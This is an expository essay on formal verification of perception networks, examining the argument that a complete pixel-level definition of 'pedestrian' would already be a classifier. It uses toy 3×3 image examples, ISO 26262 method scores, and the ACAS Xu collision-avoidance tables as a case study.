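# The argument that a complete formal definition of a perceptual class would itself be a classifier

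## What a formal definition of "pedestrian" would have to contain

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit does what it is supposed to do. Chip designers routinely use it, and programmers have used it to find bugs and security holes. Researchers would like to extend it to the neural networks that recognise people and vehicles in a self-driving car's camera images. A proof needs an exact statement of what the network should do, so the statement for a network that recognises pedestrians would have to define what counts as a pedestrian.

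According to one argument, demanding a formal definition of "pedestrian" is self-defeating, because a complete definition written in terms of pixels would already be a pedestrian detector and nothing would be left to learn. Judging this argument requires knowing how a computer represents an image, what a proof of correctness consists of, and what "complete" means for a definition.

### Images, classifiers and learning

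A digital colour image is an array of whole numbers between 0 and 255, with three numbers for each pixel giving the strengths of red, green and blue. An image 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high has 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 numbers. In *Lecture 2* of a University of Washington course on deep learning, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between such an array and what a person sees in the picture.

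A classifier is a function that takes an array and returns a label from a fixed list. The simplest kind has two labels, yes and no. A detector also locates each pedestrian in the image, usually by drawing a box. The argument about definitions needs only the yes/no version, because a detector that draws a box around a pedestrian has also labeled the image "yes".

One could in principle specify a classifier by listing every possible image with its label, but the list would be far too long to write out. Farhadi and Pratt point out that there are about 10^308 possible black-and-white images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and for the colour image above, the number of possible arrays has roughly fifteen million digits. A usable definition must therefore be a rule enormously shorter than the list.

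Machine learning gets its rule from examples. People collect images and attach to each the label they take to be correct, which the field calls the ground truth. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the standard recipe. The network computes a function f_w from images to labels, where w stands for its adjustable numbers, or weights. A loss function ℓ gives a penalty for each example (x_i, y_i), larger when the network's output for the image x_i is further from the label y_i. Training looks for the weights that minimise

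L(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(w, (x_i, y_i)) + λR(w),

which is the average penalty over the m examples plus a term, λR(w), that favours simpler functions. The word "pedestrian" appears nowhere in this except through the labels. Nobody tells the network what a pedestrian is. It receives images that people have sorted, and the optimisation finds some function that sorts them in nearly the same way.

### What a proof of correctness needs

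*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure that takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have. The output is yes or no. A yes means that S satisfies Φ in every situation that E allows, and some tools also supply the proof. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails.

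For a pedestrian classifier, S is the trained network with its weights frozen, and E describes which images the camera might deliver. Φ would have to be something like "the network returns yes for exactly those images that contain a pedestrian". Anyone who has the weights can write S down in full. E is hard to write down, for separate reasons. But without Φ, the verifier has no correctness claim to check. One could still prove other properties of the network, for instance that its output never changes when a single pixel changes by 1, but a network that answered "no" to everything would also have that property.

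Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why labelled examples can't serve as Φ. A training set is finite, and nobody can guarantee that it represents the images the car will encounter, whereas a specification is valuable because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases. Successful training also doesn't verify the network, because training has already fitted it to those same examples as closely as the method allows.

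The lack of a specification matters in ordinary engineering as well as in proofs. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software-checking methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods cannot be used, even on the generous assumption that engineers can read and understand the implementation.

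### Complete and partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki write a specification as a pair of conditions. The precondition, pre, picks out the legal inputs, the ones about which the specification makes any demand. The postcondition, post, relates the input to the output. A function F meets the specification if

for every input I: if I satisfies pre, then (I, F(I)) satisfies post.

A specification for a program F that computes reciprocals could have the precondition that the input x is not zero and the postcondition that x · F(x) = 1. This specification is complete because only one output satisfies it for each legal input. If the postcondition required only that F(x) have the same sign as x, many outputs would satisfy it, and the specification would be partial. A partial specification may allow more than one output for a legal input, but it must allow at least one, or no program could meet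 it. Each of its requirements can be exact even though together they don't determine a single output.

For a yes/no classifier there is a handier way of putting this. A condition C is sufficient for the class if every image that satisfies C gets the label yes:

I satisfies C ⇒ F(I) = yes.

It is necessary if every image with the label yes satisfies it:

F(I) = yes ⇒ I satisfies C.

Meeting a sufficient condition is enough to make something a pedestrian, while a necessary condition is one that every pedestrian must meet, such as Salay and Czarnecki's condition of being under eight feet tall. If a single condition C is both necessary and sufficient, then the classifier F must satisfy F(I) = yes exactly when the image I satisfies C. C is then a complete specification of the classifier, because it permits only one label for each image. People usually mean this kind of condition when they ask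 for "the definition" of a class.

### A class small enough to define

For a very small class one can carry the whole thing out by hand. Take black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels, and write p_rc for the pixel in row r and column c, with 1 for black and 0 for white. There are nine pixels with two values each, so there are 2^9 = 512 images. Let the class be "contains a full vertical line". An image belongs to it if all three pixels of some column are black:

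V(I) = (p_11 ∧ p_21 ∧ p_31) ∨ (p_12 ∧ p_22 ∧ p_32) ∨ (p_13 ∧ p_23 ∧ p_33).

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and each bracket covers one column. The precondition is empty (every image is a valid input), and the postcondition is that F(I) = yes exactly when V(I) holds.

The easiest way to count the images in the class is to count those outside it. A column of three pixels has 2^3 = 8 patterns, only one of which is all black. An image has no full vertical line when each of its three columns has one of the other seven patterns, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 such images. That leaves 512 − 343 = 169 in the class. Counting directly gives the same number. Each column is full in 2^6 = 64 images, each pair of columns in 8, and all three in 1, so the total is 3 × 64 − 3 × 8 + 1 = 169.

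An image whose rows, from top to bottom, are 1 0 1, then 0 0 1, then 1 1 1 gets the label yes. The first bracket fails at its second pixel and the second bracket fails at its first, but the third holds because the right-hand column is 1, 1, 1. The diagonal 1 0 0, 0 1 0, 0 0 1 gets the label no because all three brackets fail. The same procedure labels any of the 512 images after at most nine look-ups, so the formula is itself a classifier, and no one had to collect examples or train anything.

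The formula also decides cases that the English phrase leaves open. An all-black image satisfies V three times over, so it "contains a full vertical line", although many people shown a black square would not say they see a line in it. If that answer seems wrong, the formula can be changed, but any complete specification must either include or exclude the black square.

Two conditions could partially specify the same class. "The left column is all black" is a sufficient condition, and it holds for 64 images. "At least three pixels are black" is a necessary condition, and it fails for 46 images (one with no black pixels, nine with one, and thirty-six with two). Together they fix the labels of 110 images and leave the other 402 open. Of the 2^512 possible yes/no classifiers for 3 by 3 images, V allows exactly one, while the two partial conditions allow 2^402. Both conditions are true and exact,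 and a verifier could check a network against either, but nearly all the classifiers that pass would be useless for finding vertical lines.

### From a line to a pedestrian

The toy class V, "contains a full vertical line", is still easy to define in a large image, so size, the obvious difference between V and "pedestrian", is not the main difficulty. For a black-and-white image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the formula for V has 1,920 brackets of 1,080 terms each, or about two million terms. A program of a few lines can write it out because every bracket follows the same pattern. V is easy to define because each pixel affects the answer in a fixed way. If p_11 is white, the left column is not a line, whatever the rest of the image looks like.

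No pixel has a fixed relation to whether an image shows a pedestrian. Farhadi and Pratt, whose running example is a cat, note that all the pixels change when the camera moves, and that colour values depend on the surface materials and the light source as well as on what is in view. The same coat produces high numbers at noon and low ones at dusk. A white coat and a black coat produce different numbers in the same light, and either may match the wall behind it. A definition in terms of pixels would have to include all the arrays that pedestrians in these coats produce, and exclude those in which the same numbers come from a coat on a hook.

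Distance changes the size of the pattern. A person 50 metres away appears one fifth as tall as the same person at 10 metres, and so covers about one twenty-fifth as many pixels. The definition still has to cover distant pedestrians. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) requires recognition at 50 metres, because a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs roughly that distance to stop comfortably. Pose changes the shape of the pattern, because people stride, crouch, push prams and sit in wheelchairs. Occlusion removes part of it. If a parked van hides everything but a head and one shoulder, the definition must still settle whether the image contains a pedestrian, so it needs a numerical rule for how much of a person is enough. These variations also combine. The definition must include a crouching figure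 in dark clothes, half hidden, at dusk, at 50 metres, and exclude a bin bag in an otherwise identical image.

A formal definition of "pedestrian" cannot just require an image's pixel values to be close to those of a known pedestrian image, because numerical closeness does not reliably match how similar two images look to a person. Farhadi and Pratt illustrate this with three altered copies of one photograph: one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel, and one with a colour tint. All three are the same numerical distance from the original, but a person would notice the covering immediately and not see the shift at all.

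A precondition could shrink the task of specification by limiting the inputs it covers. Salay and Czarnecki leave the precondition empty in their example, so their classifier must classify every array of numbers, nearly all of which look like static. Gauerhof and colleagues restrict their car to UK roads in daylight. But a specification over pixels must state its precondition in terms of pixels too, and "taken in daylight on a UK road" is no easier to define that way than "contains a pedestrian".

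Working engineers write their requirements in English. Some of the requirements from Gauerhof and colleagues are exact. The component must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position, and in a video sequence it may miss an object in no more than 1 frame in 5. The data must also include a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, which the accompanying text explains as a range of ages, sizes, gaits and poses, and every pedestrian in the data must be correctly labelled. These requirements are sensible guidance for people who can already recognize a pedestrian, but none of them defines one.

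Translating the English into logical notation does not help by itself. Salay and Czarnecki formalize a sufficient condition, that the image shows an object with two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. The result is a correct formula of first-order logic, built from predicates such as Leg(l) and Torso(t). But evaluating it on an actual array requires knowing which sets of pixels are legs, which is the original problem again for a smaller object. They call this the grounding problem. The formula V avoids it because V is written in terms of pixel values, which a computer can read directly. Salay and Czarnecki suggest jointed wire-frame models of the body as a vocabulary closer to the image, but concede that the kind already used for pedestrians is still partly learned from training examples.

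The latest revision of Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's paper, first released as *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), calls a formal definition of each type of road user "extremely difficult, if not impossible". This is the judgement of experienced people and is probably sound, but the paper doesn't prove it. If such a definition is extremely difficult but possible to write, one can still ask what the finished definition would be.

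## The argument that the definition would already be the detector

Suppose someone finishes the definition, a formula D over pixel values that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian.

1. D is complete, so it fixes one label for every image I: yes if D(I) is true, no if D(I) is false.
2. D contains only pixel values and operations with exact meanings, such as "and", "or", addition and comparison. Anyone can work out whether D(I) is true by putting in the pixels of I and following the rules, and a procedure of that kind is an algorithm.
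3. Let F_D be the function that runs this algorithm on an image and returns the label. F_D takes an array of numbers and returns a label from a fixed list, so F_D is a classifier.
4. F_D is correct on every image. The specification demands yes exactly when D(I) is true, and that is when F_D returns yes.
5. A trained network f_w meets the same specification only if f_w(I) = F_D(I) for every image I. At best, training reproduces the answers that F_D already gives, and wherever the network answers differently, the network is wrong. Learning therefore has nothing to add.

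All five steps work for V, the formula for full vertical lines in 3 by 3 images. A network trained on the 512 images could at best return the same labels that V already returns.

The definition of a classifier doesn't require training, though step 3 may look like a trick because people usually think of classifiers as trained. Crook, Morgan and colleagues point out in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning* that a classifier must be computable for anyone to implement it, and a formula written by hand meets that condition as fully as a neural network does.

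Step 4 makes F_D correct by stipulation, but only relative to D. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a 2012 paper by Spanfelner, Richter and other engineers at the certification company TÜV SÜD and the parts maker Bosch, describes an airbag whose designers had defined "accident" as acceleration beyond a certain value in a certain direction. The definition was complete and a computer could evaluate it. Then a car hit a pothole, which produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened and caused an accident. As far as anyone could tell, the software did what its specification required. Similarly, a proof that F_D satisfies D would not show that D matches what people mean by "pedestrian". The argument assumes that it does, but anyone with an actual candidate for D would have to check it against people's judgements.

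Step 5 compares labels and nothing else. It leaves out how long F_D takes to run and how much work went into writing D.

### The dilemma

If developers have D, they can run F_D and don't need a learned detector. If they don't have D, they cannot write the part of the property Φ that means "contains a pedestrian", so they cannot state what it would mean for a learned detector to be fully correct, let alone prove it. Either way, they cannot end up with a learned detector that they both needed and proved fully correct.

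Salay and Czarnecki point out that engineers turned to learning for perception partly because perception is so hard to specify. Engineers don't need to train a network to sort a list of numbers, because "in ascending order" is easy to define and program. They disproportionately use neural networks for tasks that nobody could define, so a verifier who works on neural networks should expect the definition to be missing.

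Salay and Czarnecki propose a rule for car makers: before a team builds a learned component, it must assess whether ordinary programming could acceptably meet the safety requirement, and if so, it must use ordinary programming. Their example of a requirement that programming could meet is "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which they think engineers could specify precisely and implement with radar, laser sensors and signal processing. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" doesn't qualify, because nobody knows the full set of necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian. They add that a team can sometimes replace the pedestrian requirement with the obstacle requirement, since a car that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian. This is enough for avoiding people, but a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles also has to identify which one is a person.

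Their reason for the rule differs from the one in step 5, though. They prefer programming because learned components are immature and hard to check. That reason doesn't rule out a learned component being useful even where a definition exists.

### Who makes the argument

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give the most explicit version of the argument in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Their example is a network that controls a car and must slow the car down as soon as a stop sign appears in the front view. Writing this requirement as a constraint on the network's inputs and outputs would require capturing the position, shape and orientation of all possible stop signs at the pixel level. They call this "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and later credit the doubt to Seshia and Sadigh (2016). If it were possible, they argue, nobody would need machine learning for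 the task, because a programmer could turn the specification directly into a stop-sign detector.

Xie and colleagues offer this argument as motivation for their own proposal, which replaces the missing definition with a second trained network, and they don't defend its individual steps. Their example is a stop sign, which has a prescribed shape, colour and wording, and people rarely disagree about whether something is one. The difficulty they describe therefore lies almost entirely in defining the sign in terms of pixels, whereas with pedestrians the concept itself is also vague.

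In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) make the argument using pedestrians as the example. The property they would like to prove is that a car detects and avoids all pedestrians in any image that contains some. Checking this for a given image requires knowing whether it contains pedestrians, and where. They observe that anyone who could read that off the image without mistakes would already have solved the initial problem, which they identify as the safe self-driving car. The claim about the car goes too far, because they themselves divide the property into detecting all pedestrians and avoiding all the detected ones, and a perfect reader of images would have solved only the detection.

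*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the argument about neural networks in general, without mentioning images. It says that applying formal methods requires a precise mathematical account of correctness, and that if we had one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". This is defensible if "correctness" means a complete specification, but false if it means any property that one might want to prove. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe a neural network version of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose inputs already carry a meaning, such as the position of an intruding aircraft. Researchers wrote safety properties for it as constraints on those inputs and proved them, but these were separate safety requirements, not a complete specification.

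The idea has a precedent in software testing. In the early 1980s, Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker discussed programs that people write to find an answer and would not need to write if they already knew it. Testers of such programs have no test oracle, which is a standard to compare the output with. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) places learned systems among these "non-testable" programs.

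The argument about pedestrians differs from Davis and Weyuker's point, which was that a program is unnecessary when its answers are already known. To conclude that a known definition also makes a program unnecessary, one has to assume that getting from the definition to the answers is easy. A programmer can define the ten-thousandth prime number exactly and still have to run a program to learn that it is 104,729. With pedestrians, by contrast, almost anyone can give the answer for a single clear image, but nobody can supply the definition.

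### Impossible, unavailable or useless

People who make the argument often conflate three claims about D: that nobody could write it, that nobody has written it, and that it would be useless if written. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and the dilemma doesn't depend on all of them.

If someone settled a label for every possible pixel array, borderline cases included, the list of labelled arrays would be a complete definition of the class, however impractical. The claim that nobody could define the class over pixels is therefore strictly false, and any serious version of it must be about the length of the definition or about settling the labels. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) separates these two obstacles. One is complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that implements the specification. The paper reports a conjecture that many tasks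 have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code. That is long, but programmers maintain longer programs. The other obstacle is that people may not agree on what the specification should be. The paper's examples are content recommendation, email drafting and translation, so applying its argument to pedestrians is an extrapolation.

Another argument that D is impossible starts from dictionaries. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes the Merriam-Webster definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and observes that each attempt to make it precise replaces one term with supposedly more primitive terms "without ever reaching a fixed point". This is a good reason to expect no help from dictionaries, but it doesn't show that D cannot exist, because a formula over pixels does reach a fixed point at the pixel values, as V does. Salay and Czarnecki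 cite psychological evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that people also rely on examples. If that is right, D would probably be closer to an enormous collection of special cases than to a neat rule, which makes it unattractive to write but not impossible.

The claim that nobody has D is much better supported. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network developed by Audi that computes from a camera image where the car should head next. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right, but found it "practically impossible" to express the bend as constraints over the input variables. They still treat the images with such a bend as a definite set in their mathematics, and assume that an oracle, such as a human,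 can say whether any given image belongs to it. On this account, the class exists and people can check membership one image at a time, but nobody has a formal description of it.

More recent work agrees, mostly in milder words. Knauss (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, quotes the view that detailed specifications are "difficult" when the input has many dimensions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a persistent "specification bottleneck" in which safety requirements rarely come as complete formal specifications and are instead scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unwritten expectations. Both papers describe the state of engineering and don't establish what is possible in principle.

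The remaining claim, the conclusion of step 5, is that D would be useless. This claim is conditional (if we had D, learning would add nothing), so evidence about whether anyone has D neither supports nor undermines it. It makes the demand for a definition look self-defeating, while the other two claims make the demand look hard or impossible to meet. Someone who believes D is impossible doesn't need this claim, because they never have to decide what to do with D.

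The dilemma requires only that D is unavailable now and would make learning unnecessary if it became available. Xie and colleagues could therefore drop "if not impossible" without weakening their argument. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also claim more than the dilemma requires when they say that no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists and that any handmade one would be tiresome to build and still incomplete.

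### What it costs to go without the definition

Car makers don't have D, and Spanfelner and colleagues describe how this affects the development process that ISO 26262 prescribes. Engineers picture the process as a V. They refine a safety goal down the left side into system requirements, software requirements, an architecture, modules and code, then check each result up the right side against the layer that specified it. The process works as long as each layer specifies the next.

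For object recognition, engineers cannot turn "recognise the obstacles that matter" into software requirements. They have only a database of sample recordings with their classifications, which, like any set of examples, leaves most situations unspecified. Lower-level tests can show that the learning algorithm works as designed and, in the authors' example, that the neurons behave like neurons, but they cannot connect the trained result to the safety goal. The authors conclude that classic verification becomes "largely ineffective" with respect to safety goals. They describe only the consequences of lacking a full description, and do not address whether having one would make learning pointless.

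The estimate by Salay and Czarnecki that about half of the standard's checking methods need a specification comes from a score that they worked out in 2018. ISO 26262 sorts safety requirements into four levels by the risk involved, from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D (the letters stand for Automotive Safety Integrity Level). At each level the standard may recommend a checking method, highly recommend it, or take no position. For the methods of one type, either verification or testing, the score at level a is

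S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

where both sums run over all methods m of that type. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still apply the method under the condition in question and 0 if they cannot. Suppose there were three methods, two highly recommended and one recommended, with a total weight of 5. If a missing specification ruled out one of the highly recommended methods, the score would be 3/5, or 0.6. Averaging the scores over the four levels gives the following results.

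| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an implementation nobody can interpret | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly vary between levels. Some methods still work without a specification because people can judge a classifier without a written standard. For example, someone reviewing an interpretable pedestrian classifier step by step can spot bad logic because everyone knows well what a pedestrian is.

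A neural network for pedestrian detection typically has neither a specification nor an interpretable implementation, and the table has no row for that case. However, if removing a specification or an explanation never makes a method easier to apply, then any method that works without either must also work in both rows of the table. The score for such a network is therefore at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

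These figures rest on the two researchers' own judgement of which methods apply, and they weigh recommendations rather than the number of faults each method would catch. They also concern the 2011 edition of a standard written for programmed software. Tools for verifying neural networks have improved greatly since 2018, but according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), work on them has concentrated on a narrow set of properties. The most notable is local robustness, which requires that small changes to a particular input leave the output unchanged. A network that always answers "no" would also meet this requirement.

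The lack of specifications affects more than proofs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives it as the reason why safety analysis of learned perception is hard, and notes that ordinary software engineering also depends on specifications. Engineers use them to write unit tests, to build large systems from separate modules, and to verify one component on the assumption that the components around it meet their own specifications.

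### What a reply can deny

The argument assumes four things about D, and a reply can deny any of them.

1. D is complete. Step 1 needs a label for every image. A requirement that leaves some labels open doesn't determine a classifier, so there is still something to learn. Crook and colleagues take this way out for a classifier that recognises cats: lacking a specification of "cat", they ask what else one can verify, for example whether the classifier gives the same label throughout a region of similar inputs. The price is that a network can meet such requirements and still be wrong about cats.

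2. D ranges over pixels. F_D can do the detector's job because its input is exactly what the camera delivers. A definition over something else would not be a detector that a car could run on its camera images. Girard-Satabin and colleagues, for instance, state their property in terms of the settings of a simulator, which include the number and positions of the pedestrians.

3. Someone can evaluate D in practice. Step 2 gives an algorithm in principle only. The complete list of labelled images is an exact definition that no computer could store, and a formula that took a year to evaluate on each image would define the class perfectly well and be no use in traffic.

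4. D stands on its own. A specification could contain the clause "a person who looked at this image would say that it shows a pedestrian", or it could call on a second trained network, as Xie and colleagues propose. Either clause can fix a label for every image. But evaluating the first takes a person, and evaluating the second takes a network that somebody had to train, so learning would not have become unnecessary.

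## Whether having a definition would make learning unnecessary

Step 5 of the argument concludes that learning has nothing to add once D is available, but it does not account for the work of finding D or the time and memory needed to run it. Learning could help with any of these.

### A trained network is a formula over pixels

Anyone who has a network's weights can write the network out as a formula. Most of the calculation consists of weighted sums, which are simple equations. Each neuron then applies an activation function to its sum. A widely used one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

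Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, present a program for proving properties of networks, and represent each neuron by two variables, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the value after it. Call them b and a. Take a neuron that reads two pixels, p and q, with weights 1 and −1 and a constant of −20. Its formula is

b = p − q − 20, and
(b ≥ 0 ∧ a = b) ∨ (b < 0 ∧ a = 0).

If p = 200 and q = 60, then b = 120 and a = 120. If p = 60 and q = 80, then b = −40 and a = 0. The output is positive only when p is more than 20 units brighter than q, as might happen where a white coat meets a dark wall.

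To write a whole yes/no network as one formula, one joins the formulas for all its neurons with "and", then adds the condition that the final score for "yes" is higher than the final score for "no". The resulting formula, N(I), is true for exactly those images I that the network labels "yes". Image-processing networks usually contain convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the picture. These layers also compute weighted sums, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the same method to them. Some networks use exponentials or other functions that need a richer notation, but they still have formulas.

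Evaluating N on one image is easy, because the pixels fix every b in the first layer, each b fixes its a, and so on through the layers. Proving something about all images is much harder. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes this to the "or" in each neuron's formula. A solver that tries both cases for every neuron may face 2^n combinations for n neurons, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300-neuron networks that Katz and colleagues studied. Their program postpones each choice until it is necessary, and in practice it can skip most of them.

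N contains only pixel values and operations with exact meanings, which is all that step 2 of the argument requires of D. If a trained network labelled every image correctly, its N would therefore be a complete definition of "pedestrian" over pixels. But people would have that definition only because they had trained the network, so the existence of a definition doesn't make learning unnecessary.

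A defender of the argument can answer that it concerns developers who have D and know it is right. Training a network doesn't put anyone in that position. An N that mislabels one image in a thousand looks much like an N that mislabels none, and showing that N is right about every image requires a separate statement of what "right" means. This answer preserves the dilemma but narrows step 5. Learning would be pointless for someone who already had a definition they could trust, but it might still be the only way to find a candidate definition.

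### Why a network cannot be its own specification

Developers could try to escape the dilemma by declaring N to be the specification. They would then have to prove that the network returns yes exactly when N(I) is true. According to Xie and colleagues, a verifier checks such a claim by compiling the network and the property into one formula and searching for an input that makes the formula false. Here, that input would be an image on which the network and N disagree. Since N is just the network written out, no such image exists, and the proof succeeds.

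Every network, however bad, matches its own formula. Suppose all the weights are 0 and the final scores are always 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". The formula for this network reduces to "0 > 1", which is false for every image. The network matches this formula by returning "no" for every image, but a car that relied on it would never detect anyone.

Engineers sometimes treat a program as its own specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, lists "the system itself" among the things that serve as specifications in practice, particularly for old systems where any change counts as unwanted. This is useful to someone rewriting an old program who wants the new one to behave identically. N could likewise be the standard for a different network, but only if somebody had grounds for trusting N.

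### ACAS Xu, a definition too large to use

A definition that people have and trust can still be too large or too slow to run. A well-documented example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a complete table of answers before anyone trained the neural network version discussed earlier.

The table describes an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, by seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's last advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and turns to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table has 120 million states with a score for each advisory, or 600 million numbers. In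 the simplest case, the system rounds the measured encounter to the nearest state in the table and issues the advisory with the best score. The table therefore serves as D, and looking up an answer in it serves as F_D.

The table takes up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, even after the designers thinned it out from hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. They therefore wanted something that would run on existing hardware, and estimated that it should take up less than 120 megabytes.

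In 2016, Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table's scores. The network has about 600,000 weights and takes up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. Its best advisory differs from the table's in 2.07% of the states. In the 2018 work, a single network like this took about 50 times as long to run as a table look-up. Julian and colleagues therefore split the job among 45 small networks with about 11,000 weights each. Only one of these has to run for any given state, which made them slightly faster than the table.

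For ACAS Xu, a complete definition existed and a computer could run it, yet engineers still had a good reason to train a network. This refutes step 5 as a general claim. But as Girard-Satabin and colleagues emphasise, the network's inputs bypass perception completely. The task therefore isn't perceptual, and we can't tell from it whether a definition of "pedestrian" would be too large to use.

The defender can also reply that the engineers only needed a smaller table, and that learning is just one way to get it. In 2016, Julian and colleagues tried a method that involves no training, which they called origami compression. It folds the table by merging nearly identical parts. At its gentlest setting it left the advisories almost unchanged, but even at its harshest the result was still over 120 megabytes. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues did much better in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with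 Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). A binary decision diagram works through a series of yes/no questions about an input, and stores any repeated part of the series only once. They reduced each of five tables, each with about 90 million states, from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory.

| Representation | Size | States where the best advisory changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original table (Julian and colleagues) | over 2 GB | none |
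| Folded table, gentlest setting | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| Folded table, harshest setting | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |
| Single neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% |
| Decision diagrams for five tables of 944 MB each (Boniol and colleagues) | 11.9 MB in total | none |

The diagrams show that learning was not strictly necessary for storing the advisories. They don't replace the network entirely, because they leave out the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores when there are several intruders, because it combines each intruder's scores before choosing an advisory. Boniol and colleagues leave a compact exact version of the scores as an open problem.

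A better reply for the defender is that learning served a different purpose in ACAS Xu. The table supplied the correct output for every training example, so people did not have to label encounters. The network compressed answers that the engineers already had, whereas a pedestrian detector has to learn from examples because nobody can write the answers down as a rule. The defender could therefore restrict step 5 to the claim that anyone who had D would not need to learn from human labels. ACAS Xu does not contradict this weaker claim. D might be too big or too slow to run in a car, but it could still label as many training images as the developers wanted.

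The dilemma also holds up better than step 5. Its conclusion was that developers cannot end up with a learned detector that they both needed and proved fully correct. The ACAS Xu networks were needed in 2016, but they aren't fully correct if the table is the standard. In the comparison by Boniol and colleagues, five of the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues had studied matched the new tables in 92 to 99% of the states where no turn was required, but in only 57 to 70% of the states where one was. Some of the mismatch may arise because the networks had learned from an early version of the tables.

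Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built simplified systems modelled on the ACAS family. In one of them, networks of 103 kilobytes replaced a table of 1.22 gigabytes and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. They proved that aircraft following the networks' advice would never come dangerously close, given certain limits on how the aircraft can move. They did not try to prove that the networks matched the table.

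Matching the table may not be the right goal, since a complete and exact specification can still be the wrong one, as with the airbag that opened at a pothole. In the 2016 simulations, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 encounters with the table and 1.27 with the network, probably because the network varies smoothly between states while the look-up jumps from one to the next. According to step 5, the network was wrong wherever it departed from the table, yet its departures seem to have made flying safer overall. With a revised table in 2018, the small networks at first did worse than the table (1.85 against 1.47) and matched it only after changes to their training. Boniol and colleagues also checked their tables against ten safety properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks, and four of the ten failed on at least one table. They ask whether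 the ground truth should be the table or the properties.

### How short an exact definition could be

People who rely on a definition of "pedestrian" would want to read it and check that it matches what they mean. The step that turns D into a classifier implies a limit on how short such a definition can be.

Fix a formal language for writing definitions. Let |D| be the length of D in that language, and let c be the length of a program that can evaluate any definition in the language on any image. Put the two together and the result is a correct classifier of length |D| + c. Now let K be the length of the shortest program that labels every image correctly. No correct classifier is shorter than that, so

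K ≤ |D| + c, and therefore |D| ≥ K − c.

Because c depends on the language and not on the class, it matters little when K is large. If, for example, the shortest correct pedestrian classifier were 5 million characters long and the evaluating program were 100,000, every exact definition would have at least 4.9 million characters, or more than 1,600 pages at 3,000 characters a page. A definition short enough for people to audit exists only if there is also a short classifier.

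This supports the argument's underlying idea that defining the class and building a classifier are closely related tasks. But the bound concerns length, not speed. A short definition might begin "there is a scene containing a pedestrian that would produce this image", and the resulting classifier would have to search through possible scenes, which could take impractically long.

The collision-avoidance tables show how far apart length and speed can be. Nobody typed in the hundreds of millions of scores. In the simplified systems of Julian and Kochenderfer, the designers write down a reward R(s, a) for giving advisory a in state s, with penalties for near-collisions and for needless alerts. They also write down the probability T(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next. A computer then sets every score Q(s, a) to 0 and repeats the update

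Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

until the scores settle. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, the maximum is over the advisories a′ available there, and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. In words, the score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the expected score of doing the best thing afterwards. The computation takes a few minutes for a table of 36.4 million states.

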